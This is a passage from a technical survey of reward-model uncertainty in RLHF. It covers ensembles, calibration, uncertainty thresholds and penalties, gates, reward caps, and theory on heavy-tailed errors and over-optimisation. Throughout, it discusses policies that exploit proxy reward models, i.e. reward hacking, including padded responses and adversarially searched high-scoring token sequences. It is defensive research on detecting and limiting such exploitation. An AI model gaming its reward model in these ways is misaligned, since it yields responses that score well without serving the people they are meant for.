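where e_w and e_l are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses and p is the predicted probability that the preferred one wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.045 for a pair three points apart, so a comparison with a foregone result adds little information. *RewardUQ* leaves the factor out, which makes H cheaper to update when new comparisons arrive.

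### Models that output a mean and a variance

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a head that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The training data contain ratings R of each attribute. Training by maximum likelihood minimises

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

which makes s match the typical distance of the ratings from their mean. If similar responses are rated 2, 2 and 2, the best s is zero. If they are rated 0, 2 and 4, it is about 1.6. The output s is therefore an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

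Newer reward models predict the whole distribution of ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested one on responses that several people had rated, and the predicted distribution had multiple peaks more often when the raters disagreed more. This is useful for finding contested responses, but it may miss over-optimisation, which mostly exploits gaps in the data, because people might all agree that an exploit is bad.

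Lou and colleagues also tried a second loss. They drew a score r = μ + αs, with α from a standard normal distribution, and minimised (r − R)². Averaged over α, this loss equals (μ − R)² + s², which is smallest at s = 0 however much the ratings vary. With the stronger of their two starting models, this version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 91.7 for maximum likelihood and 92.0 for a head with no variance output. A reward model can evidently rank responses better without its uncertainty becoming more meaningful. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the researchers trained three such models and took the largest gap between their scores.

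Banerjee and colleagues prompted generative judges, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, to score a text's aesthetic value as an interval, and to make the interval wider where people would probably disagree. They defined the true reward as the interval's midpoint, so their experiment cannot show whether scores with wide intervals are more likely to be wrong.

The table compares the costs, with K for the number of members or masks and d for the length of the embedding.

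| Estimate | Kept in memory | Computation per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | K full models | K forward passes |
| Low-rank adapters | One body and K sets of adapters | K forward passes |
| Heads on a shared body | One body and K heads | One forward pass |
| Dropout with DPO | The trained and reference policies | One pass through each, with the trained policy's last layer run K times |
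| Last-layer uncertainty | One model and a d × d matrix | One forward pass and about d² multiplications |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | One model and its curvature | One forward pass and a gradient |
| Mean and variance | One model | One forward pass |

### Calibration and selective prediction

Accurate uncertainty estimates would make optimising a noisy reward much less risky. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* simulates a choice among three responses with noisy rewards. Optimising the noisy rewards alone left the policy worse than its uniform starting point in 39% of runs, but accounting for the variances reduced this to 0.15%. The simulation used the true variances, but a developer has only estimates, so researchers check whether the estimates are large where the scores are wrong.

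One property to check is calibration, which means that the reward model's predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are right. For example, among comparisons where a calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the gap between the average predicted probability and the actual win rate within each group of similar predictions, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

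Selective prediction tests whether the uncertainty separates good predictions from bad ones. The system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines participation as the share of cases answered and selective risk as the average error on those cases. At 50% participation, selective risk is the average error on the most confident half of cases.

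A perfectly calibrated reward model can still fail the selective prediction test. Suppose that two reward models each judge 200 comparisons and get 160 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every judgement. Model B assigns 95% to half of its judgements, of which 95 out of 100 are right, and 65% to the rest, of which 65 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Keeping only the most confident half of the judgements lowers B's error rate from 20% to 5%, but A's stays at 20% because its confidence is the same for every judgement. Selective prediction tests only the order of the uncertainties, not their size. Multiplying them all by ten would not change the result, but it would make an uncertainty penalty ten times larger.

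These tests often measure confidence by the gap between two scores. *WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on people's everyday conversations with language models, has a calibration error of 2.76% by this measure after its developers rescaled the gaps on half of the test data. A low calibration error offers little protection against over-optimisation. In the case study by Pan and colleagues, the padded tip outscored the useful one by 12 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies more than 99.99% confidence in the wrong answer.

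### A weak link between disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. The members' combined predictions were well calibrated, even when the ensemble was trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. But when they used the members' disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons to train on, the model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

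Testing whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault required knowing the right answers exactly, so an oracle model was trained on all the human comparisons and its probabilities were used to generate labels for the ensemble. The error on each comparison was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. If the two were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would place about 62% of the above-median errors in the more uncertain half of the comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

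Training the members on different samples of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes more generally that disagreement reflects only errors specific to individual judges, not errors they all share.

The experiment covered only summarisation, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that ensembles may do better on more open-ended instructions. But their evidence is a set of calibration curves, and Gleave and Irving had also found good calibration alongside the weak correlation.

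### Four methods compared in *RewardUQ*

Most studies use a single estimator and judge it by the policy it helps train. *RewardUQ*, from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four estimators directly: 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen body, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with DPO, and a Bayesian linear head (the last-layer method based on differences).

The researchers trained reward models with each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; Skywork, with 77,000; and the mixture used for the Tulu 3 model, with 273,000. They started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit cost, they used adapters and dropout only on models with at most 4 billion parameters. They used RewardBench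 for the final test.

Each method gives a response an interval, r ± βu, where β sets the width. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If one response scores 7 ± 1 and the other 4 ± 1, the prediction is confident. At 7 ± 2 and 4 ± 2 it is not. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones. The paper combines the two rates, CT and CF, with the overall accuracy W into a ranking score:

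CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

For a model with 80% accuracy, 50% confident correct predictions and 4% confident wrong ones, the score is 0.595 − 0.111 = 0.48.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, although the small neural-network heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Both kinds of head keep the body frozen, and both improved markedly when that body came from an existing reward model. When it came from a general-purpose Qwen 3 model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have obtained better results with a different starting model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

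The ranking score depends partly on accuracy, which complicates these conclusions. A model that always reported zero uncertainty would make only confident predictions, and with 90% accuracy it would score 0.62, higher than the model in the example above, whose uncertainty estimates are useful. Starting from Skywork raised accuracy as well as the rate of confident correct predictions, so the higher ranking scores do not necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimates improved as much.

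The methods hardly differed in calibration. *RewardUQ* reports an expected calibration error below 0.10 in every configuration. A second measure, which checks the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability, stayed below 0.04. That measure penalises the bounds only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly while giving no information. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to study the estimates in isolation, so its results apply to RewardBench's fixed responses, which nobody had optimised against the reward models being tested.

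### Responses that optimisation has sought out

An uncertainty estimate that works well on ordinary responses can still fail under optimisation. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are bad but outscore every good response, and that an uncertainty threshold removes 90% of them. The threshold then misses one bad response in every thousand responses sampled, which would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary responses. With best-of-16, a bad response wins on about 1.6% of prompts, compared with 15% without the threshold. With best-of-1,000, one still wins on most prompts, and reinforcement learning can raise that share further by making such responses more common.

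Conformal methods, such as the one Pan and colleagues use, can guarantee how often an interval contains the observed reward, but only if the calibration and test responses are exchangeable, as though drawn at random from one pool. Training the policy breaks that assumption because the optimised responses come from a different distribution.

A more relevant test uses the responses that a policy produces during optimisation. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO with a policy and a proxy reward model of 7 billion parameters each, and a gold reward model of 13 billion. They removed the KL penalty to provoke severe over-optimisation and recorded responses every ten steps. On both Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, roughly as large in total as the single 7-billion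 model, followed the gap less closely. On the summaries, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help.

This is better evidence than held-out comparisons can give, but it does not settle whether the uncertainty estimate can identify overrated responses. The gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow during training, so they would be correlated even if the uncertainty could not distinguish overrated responses from good ones at any single step. A defence has to make that distinction among responses to the same prompt.

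Different uncertainty estimates can also disagree about which policies are risky. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with increasingly strong KL constraints. Under stronger constraints, the policies' responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the ensemble's disagreement was higher. The most constrained policy would therefore look safest by distance from the data and riskiest by ensemble disagreement.

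## From an uncertainty estimate to a restriction: thresholds, penalties and gates

An uncertainty estimate has no effect until a rule uses it to decide which response to return or reinforce. Suppose each response has a mean score r(x, y) and an uncertainty u(x, y), such as the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble's scores. The rules differ mainly in whether a high enough score can offset high uncertainty.

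### Thresholds, penalties and minima

With a hard threshold, the developer picks a cut-off τ and returns the response with the highest reward r(x, y) among those whose uncertainty u(x, y) is at most τ. A response just over the cut-off is excluded, however high its reward.

An uncertainty penalty keeps every response in contention but lowers its score. The developer maximises either

r(x, y) − λ u(x, y)

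or

r(x, y) − λ u(x, y)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is the standard deviation, u² is the variance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty of the first kind to best-of-N and treats the result as a lower confidence bound. If λu is at least as large as the error in the score, the penalised reward never exceeds the true reward. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation u, a λ of 1 puts it below the true reward 84% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also defines a pessimistic best-of-N policy, which maximises a conservative estimate based on the uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. The variance penalty appears in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with λ = 0.5 for best-of-N.

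The same paper tests the minimum, which scores each response by its lowest score from any ensemble member. This protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. The mean lacks this protection because a single faulty member can raise it. The minimum has no λ to tune, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

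Here is how the rules treat three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half the standard deviation | Mean minus the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.10 | 2.04 |

A threshold of 0.5 leaves only A. Subtracting half the standard deviation picks B, as does plain best-of-N. Subtracting the full variance picks C.

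Much of this disagreement comes from the settings. A threshold of 1 would have picked C. The standard deviation penalty picks B if λ is below 0.67, C if λ is between 0.67 and 1, and A if λ is higher. The variance penalty switches from B to C at 0.32 and from C to A at 1.25. But the form of the rule matters too. If C's mean were 2.1, a threshold of 1 would still pick it, but neither penalty would at any λ, because A or B would always score higher.

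The minimum depends on the individual scores. Suppose three members give A 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, give B 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5, and give C 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. A and C then tie at 1.8, ahead of B. If B's scores were 2.1, 2.1 and 4.7 instead, its mean and standard deviation would hardly change, but B would win. The penalties treat unusually high and unusually low scores alike, whereas a single low score determines the minimum and a single high one barely affects it.

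A variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means and standard deviations but quadruples the variances, so a λ that suits one reward model may be far too strict for another.

Multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with uncertainty avoids that problem, but it raises negative scores. Halving an uncertain score of −4 gives −2, which rewards the response for being uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses such a discount in grid worlds and simulated robot control, where a reward of zero has a clear meaning, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

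All these rules judge each response separately. Zhang and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst reward model in a plausible set, using that one model to score all the responses. Suppose one reward model gives two responses 1 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. The minimum for each response is 1, but a policy that produces them equally often averages 2 under either model, so its worst case is 2. To keep the method from becoming too pessimistic, the researchers also subtract the reward of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, from the policy's reward. This also cancels any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores.

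### One formula for the mean, the variance penalty and the minimum

Hahami and colleagues derive several of these rules from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of rewards that a response might deserve, for instance the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q but has to pay β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

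minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution follows the same steps as the one for the optimal RLHF policy. Define Q_adv as p with each reward's probability multiplied by exp(−r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The total becomes

β KL(Q ‖ Q_adv) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The first term is smallest, at zero, when Q = Q_adv, so

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

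If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so the effective reward approaches the mean. For an ensemble of K members, the effective reward lies between the lowest score and that score plus β log K, so it approaches the lowest score as β goes to zero.

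In the three-response example, the normal formula picks B at β = 10, C at β = 1 and A at β = 0.1.

The formula assumes an adversary, so it does not prove that pessimism is right. A developer who trusts p and wants the highest expected reward should use the mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating the policy as the answer to a Bayesian inference problem. When r is normally distributed under p, this adds σ²/(2β) to the mean, so uncertainty raises the reward. The reason for pessimism is therefore that optimisation tends to select overrated responses.

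For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues recommend taking β from the KL penalty already used in training, which would remove one setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. Reusing the KL coefficient can produce very strong penalties. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, a hundred times the value the paper used for best-of-N.

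The normal approximation also becomes inaccurate at such small values of β. With β = 0.1 and member scores of 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for B, it gives B an effective reward of −8.25, far below the lowest member score. The exact formula gives 1.61. It also ranks C above A, by 1.91 to 1.90, whereas the approximation ranks A far above C.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because skewness and other finer features of p are even harder to estimate than its variance. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% with five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. If the ensemble underestimated response B's variance by 71%, the estimate would be 0.66 instead of 2.25, and the full variance penalty would leave B at 2.34, ahead of C.

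A threshold is just as exposed to this noise. With five models and normally distributed scores, a response whose true standard deviation is 0.6 would pass a threshold of 0.5 about 40% of the time. About 2 in 100 responses with a true standard deviation of 1.5 would also pass.

### Where hard thresholds appear

Hard thresholds on reward uncertainty are rare in research on language models, where penalties and minima are much more common. The related work that Hahami and colleagues review includes both, along with low quantiles of a predicted reward distribution, reward models fine-tuned to be pessimistic, and a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge. It includes no method that simply excludes responses above an uncertainty threshold. Developers often filter data, but usually by other criteria. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists several RLHF methods that filter preference pairs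 by the gap between their rewards, and others that combine reward with response length.

The clearest example comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trained four networks to predict the state that follows each action. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method treats the action as unknown and moves the simulated episode to a permanent halt state with a fixed low reward. The policy trains inside this simulation, so it learns to avoid unknown actions.

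*MOPO* (2020), which appeared at about the same time, instead subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOPO and MOReL as otherwise similar. A threshold can be written as an extreme penalty. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the MOReL penalty as zero up to the threshold and equal to the maximum reward above it.

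On D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL did better on all eight datasets for the hopper and the two-legged walker, and MOPO did better on all four for the half-cheetah. This is weak evidence for thresholds in general, because the two methods also train their policies with different algorithms. Both methods deal with uncertainty about what an action will lead to, whereas a language model's next state is known, since it is the text so far plus the new token, and the uncertainty is about the reward.

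The closest equivalent in RLHF works on tokens. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own training responses as well as the reward. If a token has zero probability under this prediction, their method gives it the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning. It leaves the value of an allowed token unchanged if the policy uses only allowed tokens from then on. (A neural network normally gives every token some probability, so in practice zero has to mean a very small number.)

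To check this criterion, Dai and colleagues collected responses throughout RLHF training and paired each with one from the initial model. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose responses used only allowed tokens, about the same as on its test set. For responses with a disallowed token, it agreed on 58.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Gates that leave most samples alone

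Dai and colleagues object that KL penalties, ensembles and other uncertainty methods also change the scores of familiar responses, which the reward model may be judging correctly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, offer some evidence that such changes are mostly noise. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different random seeds and compared the uncertainty derived from their scores with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on responses from the initial policy, so the uncertainty was almost useless for predicting their quality, but it was −0.70 on unusual responses with much higher uncertainty.

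These figures support a rule that ignores small disagreements and acts on large ones. However, the unusual responses came from a policy that Bukharin and colleagues had trained to score well with one reward model and badly with the other, so the correlation of −0.70 may mostly reflect the second model's ability to recognise bad responses. The correlation would not reveal responses that both models overrate.

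A gate applies extra regularisation only to the most uncertain samples. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one when fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. It applies a KL penalty only to the images in each batch whose rewards are most uncertain, initially the top 10%.

The method estimates uncertainty by comparing ranks. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.60. Using ranks makes the three models comparable despite their different scales. The measure is also one-sided, because an image gets a negative value, and no penalty, if the proxy ranks it lower than the other models do on average.

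He and colleagues trained on two tasks, rendering text legibly and following prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. The table gives each task's score, which served as the proxy reward, and the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that neither the training nor the gate used.

| Training method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
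| None (initial model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Gate and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Gate, resets and diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The gated runs reached about the same proxy reward as training without a penalty and avoided a little under two-thirds of the fall in HPSv3. Penalising every image protected HPSv3 better but slowed progress on the task. The experiment cannot isolate the gate's contribution, because the same runs also reset the reference policy to the current policy at least every 100 steps. The diversity bonus, which rewards good images that differ from others for the same prompt, accounts for much of the remaining recovery. He and colleagues report other quality scores, but two come from the models the gate relied on.

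### A cap on the reward itself

A developer can also do without uncertainty estimates and stop the proxy reward from rising past the value at which true quality starts to fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this value the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for word overlap with a reference reply and another for having the same intent, as judged by a classifier. They used an average of other text-quality measures as a substitute for true quality.

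Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring the average of each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. The weight rises while the average is below the proxy point and falls once it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

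This method scored better than ordinary PPO and was more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. The proxy point for each reward depended on the other reward, so finding the points one at a time was less effective than finding them together.

The main difficulty is locating the proxy points, which requires some access to true quality. The researchers used ten training runs to find them, and later developed a search that works within a single longer run. A cap on the average also restricts individual responses only loosely. If the cap is 10, a policy can satisfy it when half its responses reasonably score 5 and the other half score 15 by exploiting the reward model. An uncertainty threshold could exclude the exploiting responses if the uncertainty estimate flagged them. A cap can also hold back a policy whose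 high rewards are all deserved.

### The cost of discarding candidates

A threshold discards candidates that the developer has already spent compute generating. Suppose best-of-N draws 64 responses and a quarter of them pass, leaving 16. If quality is normally distributed and independent of uncertainty, the best of 64 lies on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 lies 1.8 above it. The threshold therefore lowers the best available quality by more than half a standard deviation. Keeping 64 candidates after filtering would take 256 draws.

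The amount of quality lost to the threshold changes if quality and uncertainty are correlated. Better responses could tend to be more uncertain if the strongest answers use unusual arguments that the comparison data lack. With a correlation of 0.3, the quality of the best of the 16 least uncertain responses falls to about 1.3. With a correlation of −0.3, it is about 2.1, still below the 2.3 available without a threshold.

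These figures describe the best response available, which a perfect reward model would pick. A real one sometimes picks an overrated response instead, and a threshold is worthwhile only if it prevents enough of those mistakes to make up for the candidates it discards. A penalty discards nothing, so an excellent but uncertain response can still win if its score is high enough, but so can a bad one. If an exploit raises the reward by 20 points and the standard deviation by 3, a penalty of half the standard deviation removes only 1.5 of those points.

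### Choosing the threshold

Researchers often choose τ by trial and error. Kidambi and colleagues describe their threshold as a tunable hyperparameter. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is the largest disagreement between any two networks on the training data, multiplied by a coefficient that needs extensive tuning. This maximum is fragile because a single odd example can determine it.

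Bukharin and colleagues instead compare each response with those of the reference policy, and count it as unusually uncertain if its uncertainty is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If the reference policy's uncertainties were normally distributed, this would flag about 2.5% of its responses. They use the cut-off to collect training examples for the reward model, not to restrict the policy.

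A developer with some labelled answers can choose the threshold τ to meet a target error rate. *SAFER* (2025) does this by applying conformal calibration to the uncertainties of acceptable answers to held-out questions. The resulting threshold excludes acceptable answers at no more than a chosen rate. For a rate of 10%, it lies near the 90th percentile of those uncertainties. This calibration does not limit how many unacceptable answers pass.

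Keeping a fixed share of the candidates is simpler, but the right share varies widely. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tested this on a related problem, in which a language model answers a question 256 times and the final answer is chosen by a vote among the most confident answers. For Qwen3-8B, the best shares on five benchmarks were 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% and 96%. The researchers found these values by checking the results against the correct answers, which a developer using a reward model would not have. A share chosen on one type of prompt could be much too strict or too lenient on another.

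### When no response passes

If each response has a 25% chance of passing, it is almost impossible for all 64 to fail. If the chance is 2%, as it might be for an unfamiliar kind of prompt, all 64 fail 27% of the time. The developer then needs a fallback, such as drawing more responses, returning the least uncertain one, returning a random draw from the reference policy or declining to answer. Drawing more responses helps only if the reference policy can produce one that passes.

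A reward model can learn to detect when every candidate is poor. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains one on data in which labellers could reject all the responses to a prompt. These rejections set an acceptability threshold for each prompt, and the model scores responses relative to it, so a positive score means that a response is good enough. The threshold still applies to estimated quality, so a response that the model overrates would pass easily.

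In reinforcement learning, a threshold can distort training even when some responses pass. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses and every response that fails the threshold gets the same very low reward. If all eight fail, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. If one passes, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, however mediocre it is. Training then strongly reinforces that response only because the reward model is confident about its score.

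### When the policy moves

A fixed τ suits best-of-N sampling fairly well, because the candidates always come from the same reference policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and with it the typical uncertainty of its responses. Suppose a threshold initially passes 75% of responses and their uncertainties are normally distributed. If the average uncertainty then rises by one standard deviation, 37% pass, and if it rises by two, 9% pass. Rejecting more responses may be right if the new ones are exploits, but it also blocks real improvements that take the policy away from familiar text. The policy may also find overrated responses with uncertainties just below τ, which the threshold gives it no reason to avoid.

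One remedy is to measure uncertainty relative to recent responses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) stores the predicted reward distributions of sampled responses, computes each new response's uncertainty relative to the latest ones, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. This keeps the penalty relevant to the policy's current output. But if the policy drifts slowly into text that the reward model misjudges, that text will make up more and more of the recent responses and may no longer stand out.

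He and colleagues adjust the share of images that their gate penalises. They multiply this share by 1.1 when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the previous 20 epochs, and by 0.9 when it falls below all of them. But this average can barely change with their rank-based measure. If no two images in a batch have the same score, every reward model's win rates have the same average, so the average uncertainty is zero. Only ties can change it, and the share of penalised images stayed at around 10%. A gate based on the ensemble's standard deviation would avoid this problem, since its average can rise as the policy produces unfamiliar responses.

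## What theory says about when restriction helps

Whether a threshold or a penalty raises the true reward depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes. Theorists have worked out some cases in which errors only reduce the gains from optimisation and others in which they reverse them.

### Noise that only dilutes the gain

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is U = X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is an independent error. Suppose both are normally distributed across the reference policy's responses to a prompt, with a mean of zero. Independence makes the covariance of X and U equal to Var(X), while the variance of U is Var(X) + Var(Z). For normal variables, the expected value of X given U is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of U:

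E[X | U = u] = u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This fraction is how much of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. If X and Z both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, so the response selected by best-of-1,000 has a proxy reward of about 4.6 and an expected true reward of 2.3. If the noise Z instead has a variance of 4, the fraction falls to one fifth. The selected response's proxy reward then rises to 7.2, while its expected true reward falls to 1.4.

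As N grows, the gap between proxy and true reward widens, but the true reward never falls, because the share is positive and the same at every score. This model therefore cannot produce the rise and fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. A restriction based on uncertainty would also achieve nothing, because every response has the same uncertainty. A penalty would lower all the scores equally, and a threshold would pass either every response or none.

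Restriction can help when some responses have much noisier scores than others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of responses and 3 for the other 1%, regardless of their quality. The true reward and the error are still independent, and the true reward accounts for 75% of the proxy's variance overall. But it accounts for 80% in the first group and only 10% in the second, and the second group supplies most of the extreme scores. Best-of-100 usually still picks an accurately scored response, and its expected true reward is just under 2. Best-of-10,000 almost always picks a noisy one, and its expected true reward is only about 0.8. A threshold that excluded the noisy 1% would raise the best-of-10,000 figure to 3.4.

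### Heavy-tailed errors

In that example, the frequency of very large errors determines the outcome. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove what happens as optimisation becomes very strong. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding z shrinks more slowly than e^(−tz) for every t > 0 as z grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while distributions with power-law tails are heavy-tailed.

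If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds z is 1/z³. A policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% and leave the relative probabilities of other responses unchanged. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats. If the tail were e^(−z) instead, raising the chances to the same levels would produce a divergence of about 10 nats in each case.

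If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under any policy approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence between the two policies approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case where the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no better than before optimisation. Their proof does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. It shows that policies with this outcome exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

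A KL penalty does suffice if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The true reward of the optimal policy then grows without limit as the penalty's weight β approaches zero. The optimal RLHF policy weights responses by exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β) · exp(Z/β). Because the true reward X and the error Z are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of X, so lowering β always raises the average true reward. This holds even in the example with 1% noisy responses, where a larger N eventually makes best-of-N worse. The argument fails for a heavy-tailed error, because the average of exp(Z/β) is then infinite.

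The same division appears if a developer accepts any response whose proxy reward exceeds a cut-off, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. If the independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, almost every response above a very high cut-off passes because of one extreme error. As the cut-off rises, the average true reward of accepted responses then returns to the reference policy's average. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

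Neither set of results uses an uncertainty estimate for individual responses. A developer could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the proxy reward, since a bounded quantity cannot have a heavy tail. But a cap can distort the goal if the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore huge profits and losses if its developers clipped its reward.

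### What the tails look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a language model's output.

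Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find attacks on language models. The best sequence scored only about two points above average and was astronomically improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

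This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the researchers measured scores rather than errors, and could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Yet Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation under a KL penalty, which the theory rules out if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. For example, features that earn undeserved points may also make a response worse. They cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

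Even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can stop the gains. In the paper's counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so the average true reward approaches 1 as the cut-off rises, instead of continuing to grow. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but selection still favours the better responses within that range.) An uncertainty estimate would help here, because the overrated responses are also the ones with noisy scores.

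### Coverage and the limits of any method

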